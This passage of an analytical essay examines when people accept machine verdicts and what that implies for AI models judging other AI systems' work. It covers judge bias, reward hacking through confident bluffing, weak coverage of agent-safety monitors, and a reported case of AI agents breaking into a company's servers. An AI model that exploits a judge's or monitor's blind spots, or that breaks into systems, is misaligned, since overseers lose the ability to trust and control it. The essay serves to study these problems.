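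The two results conflict less than their names suggest. The people in Logg's experiments had not first watched the algorithm fail. Their preference for it also weakened when the alternative was their own judgment instead of another person's, and experienced forecasters gave its advice less weight than amateurs did. An expert whose work a machine may take over compares the machine with her own judgment and has probably seen it make mistakes, so both sets of experiments predict that she will resist.

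Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people resisted an algorithm less when they could slightly adjust its forecasts. Behavioral Scientist describes a preliminary study in which Dietvorst asked people what would make them switch from their own judgment to the algorithm. They compared the algorithm with the score they needed to win a bonus and overlooked that their own forecasts were worse. When the algorithm was the default and he asked what would make people switch away from it, they used it much more and did better.

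This may be why chess players accepted engines' judgment even though engines were known to misjudge fortresses. Players who check their games with an engine see far more of their own mistakes than the engine's.

### People who never had the choice

Unlike the people in these experiments, an underwriter whose employer sold loans to Freddie Mac had to work with the system her employer adopted, whatever she thought of it. Yasseri and colleagues distinguish trusting a machine from being subject to its authority. For example, software may recommend how to share out work among staff. The staff may be free to question the recommendations, or a manager may turn them into assignments that stand unless an employee justifies a change. The software has more authority in the second case, even though it is no more accurate and the staff trust it no more. Iga Swiatek described this kind of authority at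 Wimbledon when she said she had doubts about the line calls but had to trust them.

The choices people make in laboratory experiments therefore best explain what experts do when they can ignore a machine, as clinicians and Kentucky bail judges could, but explain little about why an organisation takes that freedom away.

Comparing a machine with an individual official may also be a mistake. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that most automation of decisions about hiring, credit and college admission replaces a bureaucracy that has written rules, several officials and procedures for challenging a result. Institutions built those procedures because individual officials are inconsistent and their reasoning is hard to inspect. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg makes the same point about the duty to give reasons. The opacity of human reasoning therefore doesn't excuse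 leaving a machine's decision unexplained.

The effect on a bureaucracy depends on where the machine's rule comes from. Programmers can put an existing written rule into software, which makes its application more consistent but doesn't settle disputes about the rule itself. Developers can also copy experts' informal judgment, as Countrywide did with its mortgage underwriters, and the copy can outperform the expert. In 1970 Goldberg fitted equations to the diagnoses of 29 clinicians, and each equation predicted patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the clinician's own weights consistently. But the equation also repeats the clinician's systematic mistakes.

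Freddie Mac instead fitted a new rule to loan outcomes, so people still had to choose what to predict but no longer had to argue about how much each fact should count. Lenders lost little by this, because repayment had always been their goal. A court that did the same would lose much more, because deciding how much youth or remorse should count is a large part of a judge's job.

### Verdicts that people can check

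Chess players trust an engine to judge a position but dispute the use of the same engine as evidence that somebody cheated. In both cases they agree on what would make the verdict right, but playing on tests only the verdict about the position. This is good evidence that people accept a machine's verdict more readily when they can check it against an outcome. The comparison is imperfect because a cheating accusation also rests on a statistical model and may end the accused player's career.

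Tennis is a counterexample, because tournaments on grass and hard courts have given ball tracking the final word even though players there cannot check a call for themselves. The only Grand Slam tournament that has kept its line judges is the French Open, where the ball leaves a mark on the clay, although men's tour events on clay do use tracking. Evidently, a rough check that seems to contradict the machine can reduce trust in it more than having no check at all.

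An outcome check can also test the wrong thing. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that a health system used to select patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's costs. Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit from the programme. Comparing its forecasts with the next year's bills would not have revealed the problem. Costs were a poor measure if the health system wanted to improve its patients' health. If it wanted to save money, the objection is to that goal rather than to the algorithm.

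### Agreement about the purpose

Credit scores and the risk scores used in courts rely on much the same statistics, so something else must explain why people received them differently. An obvious possibility is that lenders agree on the criterion but courts do not.

Lending and the courts also differ in several other ways. A refused loan applicant can try another lender, but a defendant cannot try another court, which is one reason to demand more of a government's decisions than of a company's. This difference shrinks when most lenders use the same two systems. An underwriter's manager can also tell her to follow the score, while a judge has no manager who can do that.

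Bail helps to separate these explanations. The judge and the defendant are in much the same position as at sentencing, but the judge's legal task is mainly to forecast. Bail scores still met resistance from judges in the mid-Atlantic study, and perhaps from California's voters. Agreement about the criterion was not enough to get the clinical formulas accepted either. For example, Burgess's psychiatrists and his count of favourable facts were forecasting the same thing.

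A handover can also go ahead without agreement about everything. Lenders and their critics have argued for decades about whether an accurate credit score can be unfair, and lenders have kept using scores throughout. Borrowers who object have no say in a lender's methods, so a dispute about a machine's purpose holds it back only if the objectors have some power over its adoption.

Public attitudes fit the criterion explanation better than institutions' behaviour does. Yasseri and colleagues report that people accept machines more readily for calculation and prediction than for healthcare, criminal justice or moral questions, partly because they think those areas need empathy. These findings reflect what people tell researchers, and institutions often adopt a system without asking the public.

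### Recourse and control

People judged by a machine need a way to correct its mistakes. In one automated assessment for home care, the form had a question about foot problems, and the assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. A caseworker would have seen that this answer was misleading, but the software had no field for noting that. American credit law protects against some failures of this kind, and credit scoring has remained in use under it.

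Yet people have very little recourse in some of the most settled handovers, such as live line calling and Airbus's flight limits. Airlines buy both Airbus's and Boeing's aircraft, although only Boeing lets pilots override the limits. By contrast, Eric Loomis's judge could disregard the score, and Loomis was able to appeal to the state's highest court, but the use of scores in sentencing is still disputed.

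Recourse may be a poor predictor of acceptance because institutions often grant it in response to opposition. Wisconsin's written warnings exist because Loomis challenged his sentence. NASA's first astronauts were test pilots, whose colleagues mocked them for riding in an automated capsule that a chimpanzee had flown in before them. The astronauts demanded a window, manual control of the thrusters and re-entry, and control of the rocket. NASA gave them everything except control of the rocket. A machine that leaves people a good deal of control may therefore be one they fought hard, though that control could still have made them more willing to accept it, as it did in Dietvorst's experiments.

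The experiments also left the forecaster to decide whether to use the algorithm. They did not test how people feel about a forecast of their own future that someone else can adjust.

### Money and cover

Lenders had a strong incentive to use Freddie Mac's system because Freddie Mac agreed to buy the loans the system accepted. Officials can also gain protection from blame, as the bail judges Albright studied apparently did.

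Formulas were also cheap for psychologists' employers, but that did not get the formulas accepted. Grove and Meehl suggest why with the example of an office where 20 social workers write reports for sentencing judges. If two of them could do the job as well with a formula, the other 18 have cause for concern. The clinicians who stood to lose work or standing also decided whether to use the formula. California's bail-bond companies likewise stood to lose their business, and they had the means to force a vote.

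The explanation works better if it is based on who gains, who loses, and which of them can decide. An institution that profits from a machine can impose it on employees, but will struggle to impose it on people with the power to refuse. This version covers more cases partly because it is vaguer, since afterwards there is nearly always someone who gained or lost.

It also doesn't explain chess, where players consulted engines without any institution telling them to, because an opponent who prepared with one had an advantage. Pilots obey collision-avoidance orders because the other crew is already acting on the matching order, a reason that none of the five explanations includes.

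### The cases side by side

| Case | More accurate than the expert? | Outcome check? | Agreed criterion? | Recourse or control? | Gain for the institution? | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go engines judging positions | Yes | Yes, by playing on | Yes | Players may ignore the engine | None needed | Accepted |
| Engine matches as evidence of cheating | Unknown | Seldom | Yes | The accused can contest it | Protects the game's reputation | Contested |
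| Live line calls | Probably | Little, except marks on clay | Yes | None for players | Fewer officials | Accepted, except at the French Open |
| Credit scores for loans | Yes, on loans already made | Repayment, if the loan is made | Yes, among lenders | Reasons and correction of errors | Speed and easier resale | Accepted by lenders, fairness disputed |
| Risk scores in sentencing | Probably, at ranking by risk | Arrests, which miss many crimes | No | The judge decides | Possible cover for judges | Advice only, contested |
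| Airbus flight limits | Usually | Incidents and accidents | Yes | None at the limit in normal law | Fewer accidents | Accepted |
| Formulas in clinical psychology | Equal or better | In studies, seldom in practice | Mostly | Clinicians may ignore them | Lower cost | Mostly unused (2009) |

An agreed criterion comes closest to distinguishing the accepted cases from the contested ones. All four accepted cases have one, at least among the people who chose the machine, but so do cheating accusations and clinical formulas, which were contested. Some agreement about what a machine is for therefore seems necessary for acceptance, but is evidently not sufficient.

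Seven cases are too few to settle what that something is. Five features that are either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and the table covers only a handful. The features also occur together. An outcome check nearly always comes with an agreed criterion, because a later event can prove a verdict right only if people already agree on what would make it right. The comparisons that hold the technology constant are more informative than the table because fewer things change between the two cases.

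The choice of cases is also a problem. Deep Blue, Loomis and the Airbus crashes are famous because something dramatic happened, whereas hardly anybody now thinks of automatic lifts as a handover, although people took nearly 50 years to accept them, according to Behavioral Scientist. Systems that organisations tried and quietly dropped are even harder to find. The last column also depends on when the table is filled in. In 1990 the entry for mortgage scoring would have been close to the one for clinical formulas. Anyone filling in the other columns also already knows how each case turned out.

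### Accepted on bad grounds, rejected on bad grounds

Over about twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on evidence from flawed software. By the table's criteria, the software had several advantages. Everyone agreed that the question was whether money was missing, and the Post Office could support its accusations with figures. A postmaster who believed the figures were wrong had little way to prove it. The system had a great deal of undeserved authority, and its acceptance made the errors harder to find because each conviction seemed to confirm that the accounts were right.

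Investors in subprime mortgages made a smaller version of the same mistake when they continued to trust scores after lenders had stopped asking the questions that kept the scores accurate. Clinical psychologists probably made the opposite mistake by not using formulas that predicted at least as well as they did. Patients may have had worse decisions as a result, though the studies measured forecasts and not what happened to patients whose clinicians followed the formulas.

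Some clinicians defended relying on their own judgment by saying that a formula treats the patient as an object. Grove and Meehl reply that a doctor can choose a drug from the statistics and still be kind to the patient, and that using a worse method because it feels warmer puts the practitioner's feelings ahead of the patient's welfare. This reply is convincing when patient and clinician want the same result, but it is much weaker in a criminal court, where a more accurate forecast of rearrest may lead to a longer sentence for the defendant.

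## Which features carry over to AI judges of AI

AI judges clearly benefit the institutions that adopt them, which is one of the reasons machines won acceptance elsewhere. Models now produce more work than people can check. Human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as its Claude models wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, imagines a firm that used to sample 10% of its transactions and can check them all once machine evaluation becomes cheap. He adds that cheaper evaluation does not by itself give the firm better grounds for acting on the results.

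The other features depend on what the AI judge has to judge.

### Proofs, programs and intentions

Proof checking in mathematics is the closest equivalent to a chess tablebase. A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs written in a formal language. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by a permitted rule, so the AI system that wrote the proof doesn't need to be reliable. But the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If someone mistakenly writes a theorem about all whole numbers greater than 5 and less than 3, any claim about them has a valid proof, because no such numbers exist.

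Tests do a similar job for computer code, but less completely. They run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A sorting program tested on only three lists can pass by storing the three answers. Speed is also easy to check, and Anthropic compares its models by asking each new one to make a piece of code run faster without failing the correctness tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. The benchmark can show that the results match, but not that the study was worth doing.

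Most open-ended work has no such check. A research plan may take years to succeed or fail, and the result will depend as much on the people who carry it out as on the plan.

Checks on the systems that watch AI agents for harmful behaviour are also weak. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and an automated monitor examined every action before it took effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system reviewed finished work and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

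People therefore saw about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. If the monitor lets a harmful action through and nothing visibly goes wrong, no record shows the mistake. This is the selective-labels problem again, because the monitor helps decide which cases people look at. Developers can plant actions known to be harmful and count how many the monitor stops, but that only tests for harms they have thought of. Intentions are even harder to check, because the best evidence of what a model was trying to do is often its own written reasoning, which may not show why it acted.

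### Agreement with human raters

When no later event can show whether a verdict was right, developers usually compare the AI judge with people. *Thumb on the scale*, a 2026 preprint by Daniel Epstein of Monash University, reviews this research. It reports that Zheng and colleagues established language models as judges in 2023, and that their GPT-4 judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on one benchmark.

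A percentage like that can mislead, because if 90% of the answers are good, a judge that accepts everything will agree with careful human raters 90% of the time. Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for this by giving 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Epstein also cites a 2026 survey of 24 papers, in which Rao and Callison-Burch showed that the same verdicts can produce very different agreement figures, depending on how researchers treat ties, invalid answers and abstentions.

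Forum AI, a company that builds AI judges, has made one of the more careful attempts to match human judgment. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how specialists were interviewed about how they assess AI answers on the news, how the interviews were turned into written standards, and how a judge was adjusted until it reproduced the experts' labels. On whether an answer was neutral, the experts' agreement with one another had an alpha of 0.72. The judge scored 0.86 against their consensus on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge raises false alarms or misses real cases. On the quality of an answer's sources, the adjusted judge did better than unadjusted frontier models on every measure.

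This is good evidence that clear standards make a judge agree more often with experts, though it comes from a company that sells the method. It does not show that the experts are right. When they disagreed about a label, a senior expert settled it, and the hardest cases went to a larger group and then to a majority vote. A judge that matches these labels reproduces the panel's view, including any shared mistakes, much as Countrywide's mortgage software learned its underwriters' habits.

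Agreement also doesn't show how easily a judge can be fooled. Suppose human raters accept every long answer, and 90% of the long answers are correct. A judge that looks only at length will agree with the raters on every one, but anyone who notices can get a wrong answer accepted by padding it. Epstein cites an audit of marking schemes by Roy and colleagues (2026), which found that high agreement between raters does not imply that a scheme is hard to exploit.

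Researchers can avoid relying on human opinion by testing AI judges on questions with known answers. This measures the judges only on questions that don't require them, but it can expose biases that probably affect their other judgments too.

### Judges that resemble the models they judge

Several studies before 2025 found that language models favour their own output. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that the bias was stronger in models better at recognising their own text. The obvious remedy is to use a different model as the judge.

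Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this is not enough. They had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions from a benchmark covering 14 subjects, both as multiple choice and in their own words. Nine judge models then marked the free answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice results to measure each model's accuracy and how closely its mistakes resembled each judge's.

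In one example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was the judge. It marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, at 51% compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

The favouritism extended beyond families, as all nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. The remaining correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. A simple explanation is that a judge with no answer key can mark only against its own beliefs, so it gives credit to a model that holds the same false belief.

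Measuring similarity takes some care, because two accurate models will agree on most questions even if they have nothing in common. The basic formula, which Goel and colleagues refined, is:

Similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, and count them as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 810 questions and both wrong on about 10, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. They disagree on 90 questions, so each is wrong alone on 45 and both are wrong on 55. The refined version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

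Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models, grouped by accuracy. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. This is a concern because people are likely to rely on AI judges most when the work is too hard for people to check, and the judges they use then are likely to be the most capable models. However, the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and the test used multiple-choice questions. The researchers also note that this is a correlation, and that proving a cause would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse.

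Newer judges may have the same problem. Hill reports a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine frontier models, used as a panel, carried about as much information as two independent votes. A common formula for votes with equally correlated errors is:

Effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When the correlation between any two judges is about 0.44, nine judges are worth two independent votes, and a hundred are worth about 2.3. A developer who wants a better panel therefore needs judges that make different errors, because adding more of the same kind will hardly help.

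### Anthropic's rating of its own work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, has a model rate its own family's contribution. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its successors. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how people and AI shared the work, and separate Claude raters scored that division from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working entirely alone). The raters concluded that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

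If the first Claude leaves out what a human contributed, every rater works from the same incomplete account, so using separate raters does not make the rating independent. Similarly, both channels of the flight computers on Qantas 72 followed one faulty specification. The headline figure also depends heavily on the line between level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and level 4, where it completes most of the task from a general instruction. More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, so a slightly different reading of that line could move a lot of work across it, in either direction. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

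METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. These findings support the index's general message without relying on Claude's account of who did what, but they do not confirm the 26% figure.

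METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why a second opinion is useful. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

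The public cannot fully check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He defended the redactions, in remarks quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but readers still have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence.

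### Training against a judge

When an AI judge is used only to measure models, it scores whatever answers they produce. In training, its score becomes a reward. The model writes many answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If the judge scores a fault as quality, training rewards the fault in the same way.

Suppose a model gets 40% of a set of hard questions right when it tries to answer honestly. The judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, so it accepts 42% of honest answers overall. The model can also bluff with confident, well-organised answers that are never right, and the judge accepts 60% of those. Training for the judge's approval will therefore favour bluffing. If the model comes to bluff every time, the acceptance rate rises from 42% to 60% while the share of correct answers falls from 40% to zero.

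Testing the judge before training would have given little warning. If 1% of the model's answers were bluffs at that point, the judge's verdicts would have been right 89.5% of the time. After training, the same judge's verdicts are right 40% of the time.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in 2022. They treated one large model's scores as the truth, trained smaller judges to imitate them, and then optimised a language model against the smaller judges. The smaller judges' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. The fall came later if the smaller judges had been trained on more data.

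Goodhart's law applies here too, but training a model on an AI judge's scores puts much more pressure on those scores than borrowers put on credit scores. A borrower applies for a few loans, hears at most a few reasons for refusal, and has to change her finances to raise her score. A model in training may be scored on millions of attempts, with each score used to adjust it. The opponents that beat KataGo are a closer comparison, since they also found its weaknesses through repeated play. But those opponents were trained to beat KataGo, whereas a model can come to exploit a judge's weaknesses without anyone intending it.

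A model can learn successfully from a fallible judge. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers supplied by smaller ones, across 15 language tasks. Before training, the larger models averaged 75.1% accuracy and the smaller ones 79.2%. After training, the larger models averaged 82.5%. They gained most where their mistakes had differed from those of the smaller models. However, the smaller models supplied a fixed set of answers once, so training could not repeatedly test them for weaknesses.

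Goldfarb and colleagues publish their standards but keep their test questions secret, so that AI companies can't tune their models to the questions. A developer can likewise keep one judge out of training and use it only to check the results. This gives some protection, but less if that judge comes from the same model family as the training judge, because a bluff that fools one may well fool the other.

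### The same judge, run twice

How much freedom a judge has also matters. Epstein took the question from wargames, where an umpire decides whether each move succeeds and there is no correct answer. Military umpires have used methods ranging from fixed tables to free judgment for two centuries. Epstein's preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, tests what happens when an AI judge uses these methods.

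The test used 378 actions from nine scripted games about a real July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For each action, the player stated the odds of success and gave arguments for and against. An umpire then set a difficulty and could add a bonus or penalty. The action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die, adjusted for any bonus or penalty, reached the difficulty. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed, so an outcome could change only if the ruling did.

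The rulebook converts stated odds into a difficulty:

Difficulty = (100 − stated odds in per cent) ÷ 5 + 1

Odds of 60% give a difficulty of 9. In one case the die showed 10 and the rulebook added 2, so the action succeeded. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled freely on the same action, it set the difficulty at 12 and added nothing, so the same roll failed.

Epstein then ran the same judges a second time. The table shows how many outcomes changed.

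| Judge | Adjusting the rulebook's difficulty | Ruling freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

A judge that starts from a fixed number was bound to vary less, so the size of the difference is more informative than its direction. Replacing one company's model with the other's made only about three points more difference than re-running the same model, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that. For a developer, the choice between two good judge models may therefore matter less than whether the judge starts from a fixed number.

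A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but successes rose only from 271 to 279, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. Anyone who compared only pass rates would have thought the panel and the rulebook nearly agreed. Conclusions based on few rulings were also fragile. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings and changed in at least one game every time a judge ran again, while another depended on 190 and changed in only one of the four repeats.

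These results measure only stability, because Epstein had no right answers or human umpires to check the judges' correctness against. The rulebook is perfectly stable, but it relies on the odds the player states, so a player who claimed 95% would face a difficulty of only 2. The players here followed a script, but a model trained to win would soon learn to claim 95%. Epstein has also not shown that judges behave the same way when they grade AI work, and he leaves that question to a further experiment.

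### Faults that both judges pass

Freddie Mac's method of following up the cases where two judges disagreed suits AI judges well, but it leaves the cases where they agreed unchecked. Suppose an AI judge and a human rater independently assess the same 1,000 outputs. Both accept 500, both reject 300, the AI alone accepts 120, and the human alone accepts 80. Later checks on the 200 disputed outputs find faults in 30 of the AI's 120 and 40 of the human's 80.

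The comparison favours the AI. It was right in 130 of the 200 disputes, correctly accepting 90 outputs that the human rejected and correctly rejecting 40 that the human accepted. It let through fewer faulty outputs and more good ones than the human did.

So far the checks have found 30 faults among the 620 outputs that the AI accepted, a rate of 4.8%. But nobody has checked the 500 of these that both judges accepted. Suppose an auditor checks 100 of those 500 at random and finds 5 faulty. The best estimate for all 500 is 25 faults, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 56.

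| | Outputs | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 500 | About 25 (11 to 56) |
| Only the AI accepts | 120 | 30 |
| Only the human accepts | 80 | 40 |
| Both reject | 300 | Not checked |

The AI's total is now about 55 faults in 620, or 8.9%, with a range of 6.6% to 13.9%. The human's total is about 65 in 580, or 11.2%. The AI's rate is still lower, because the shared faults add the same number to both totals. But if the developer's limit is 10%, the audit is too small to show whether the AI meets it.

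These shared faults never appear among the disagreements, because both judges made the same mistake on them. Their number can be estimated from the disagreements only if the two judges err independently. Suppose 250 of the 300 outputs that both rejected were faulty. Among the faulty outputs that the human rejected, the AI accepted 30 and rejected 250. If its errors were independent of the human's, the same ratio would hold among the faulty outputs that the human accepted. The AI rejected 40 of those, so it should have accepted about 5, but the audit's estimate is about 25.

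The problem is worse when both judges are AI models. Two copies of one model might almost never disagree, and their record would look excellent because it contained hardly any disputes to check. The auditor has to find faults that the judges miss, for example by running the code or by spending a day on an output that the judges read in two minutes. A third model with the same blind spots would find few faults and make the estimate too favorable.

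### Human raters have many of the same faults

Defenders of AI judges can reply that nearly every criticism here also applies to people. Goel and colleagues cite research showing that recruiters prefer candidates with skills similar to their own, which resembles the bias the paper found in models. They also note that some other known biases of AI judges, such as a preference for long answers, sometimes appear in human raters. Human judges are inconsistent too. For example, 50 federal judges gave different sentences when working from identical files. Epstein had no human umpires for comparison, so a change in 14% to 16% of outcomes may be better than people would manage.

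Training a model to get high ratings from people creates the same pressure as training it to get high ratings from a machine. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that such training made a model better at convincing human evaluators with limited time that its answers were correct, but no better at the tasks.

People are also poor judges of their own work with AI. METR found that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. This doesn't contradict the 1.9-fold rise in the pace of benchmark progress, which measures something different, but there are reasons to doubt the larger figure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an earlier Anthropic report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. In a METR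 trial published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

Anthropic looked back at bugs that had caused incidents on its website and found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of them before release. Engineers had already missed these bugs, so the sample could only show what Claude adds to human review. A full comparison would also count false alarms and the bugs that engineers catch but Claude misses.

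These arguments are a good reason not to treat human ratings as the truth, but they don't make human and AI judges interchangeable. A careless human rater misjudges only the outputs she reviews, while one AI judge can repeat the same mistake on every output a company produces, as a shared credit formula did across many lenders. People's errors also have different causes from those of the model under review, so even a person who is less accurate overall than the AI judge may catch some faults that a second AI model would miss.

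### Limits, reasons and appeals worth copying

The shadow tournaments and error caps used in tennis are the easiest limits to copy. An AI judge could run alongside human raters before its scores take effect, with an agreed limit on faulty outputs and random audits to measure them. American lenders must revalidate their scorecards, and a developer could similarly revalidate the judge whenever it changes the judge or the model under review. Revalidation could be more frequent during training, when the model can adapt to the judge within days.

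A developer can also limit how much a judge decides. Epstein suggests letting ordinary code check whatever it can, such as whether an agent kept to its budget, and publishing the judge's share of the final score. If that share is 15%, replacing the judge can move the score by at most 15% of the total. A small change can still reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

The Airbus practice of reducing the computers' authority when sensors disagree is harder to copy. In Epstein's panel, rulings differed from the rulebook's outcome no more often when the four judges were far apart than when they were close. Each judge could also declare itself unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 0.56. Developers therefore can't assume that an AI judge will flag the cases it is likely to get wrong. They would have to show that its reported confidence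 predicts its errors before using that confidence to decide which cases go to a person.

The lender's duty to give reasons is harder to apply to AI judges, because an AI judge's explanation, like the imagined sentencing machine's, may not describe how it reached its verdict. Developers can at least test whether the stated reason matters. If the stated reason for rejecting an answer is a wrong date, correcting the date should make the judge more likely to accept it.

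Whoever publishes the results should also give reasons for them. Epstein proposes that every AI-judged evaluation state how much discretion the judge had, its exact model and settings, the marking instructions, how often it changes its verdict on a second run, the size of any human audit, and how many verdicts each conclusion depends on. When he filled in the statement for his own study, he had to report that there had been no human audit and that he had not recorded some of the settings.

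Appeals should go to something other than the same judge, since a second run under free rules may change the verdict by chance. Users have reason to appeal when a filter blocks a harmless request, and developers do when their model loses marks for a correct answer. In tennis, the limit on unsuccessful challenges discouraged frivolous appeals without punishing good ones, and a similar limit could ration the time of scarce expert reviewers. But nobody appeals against an undeserved pass, so reviewers will find the faulty outputs that a judge accepts only if they also check a random sample of accepted work.
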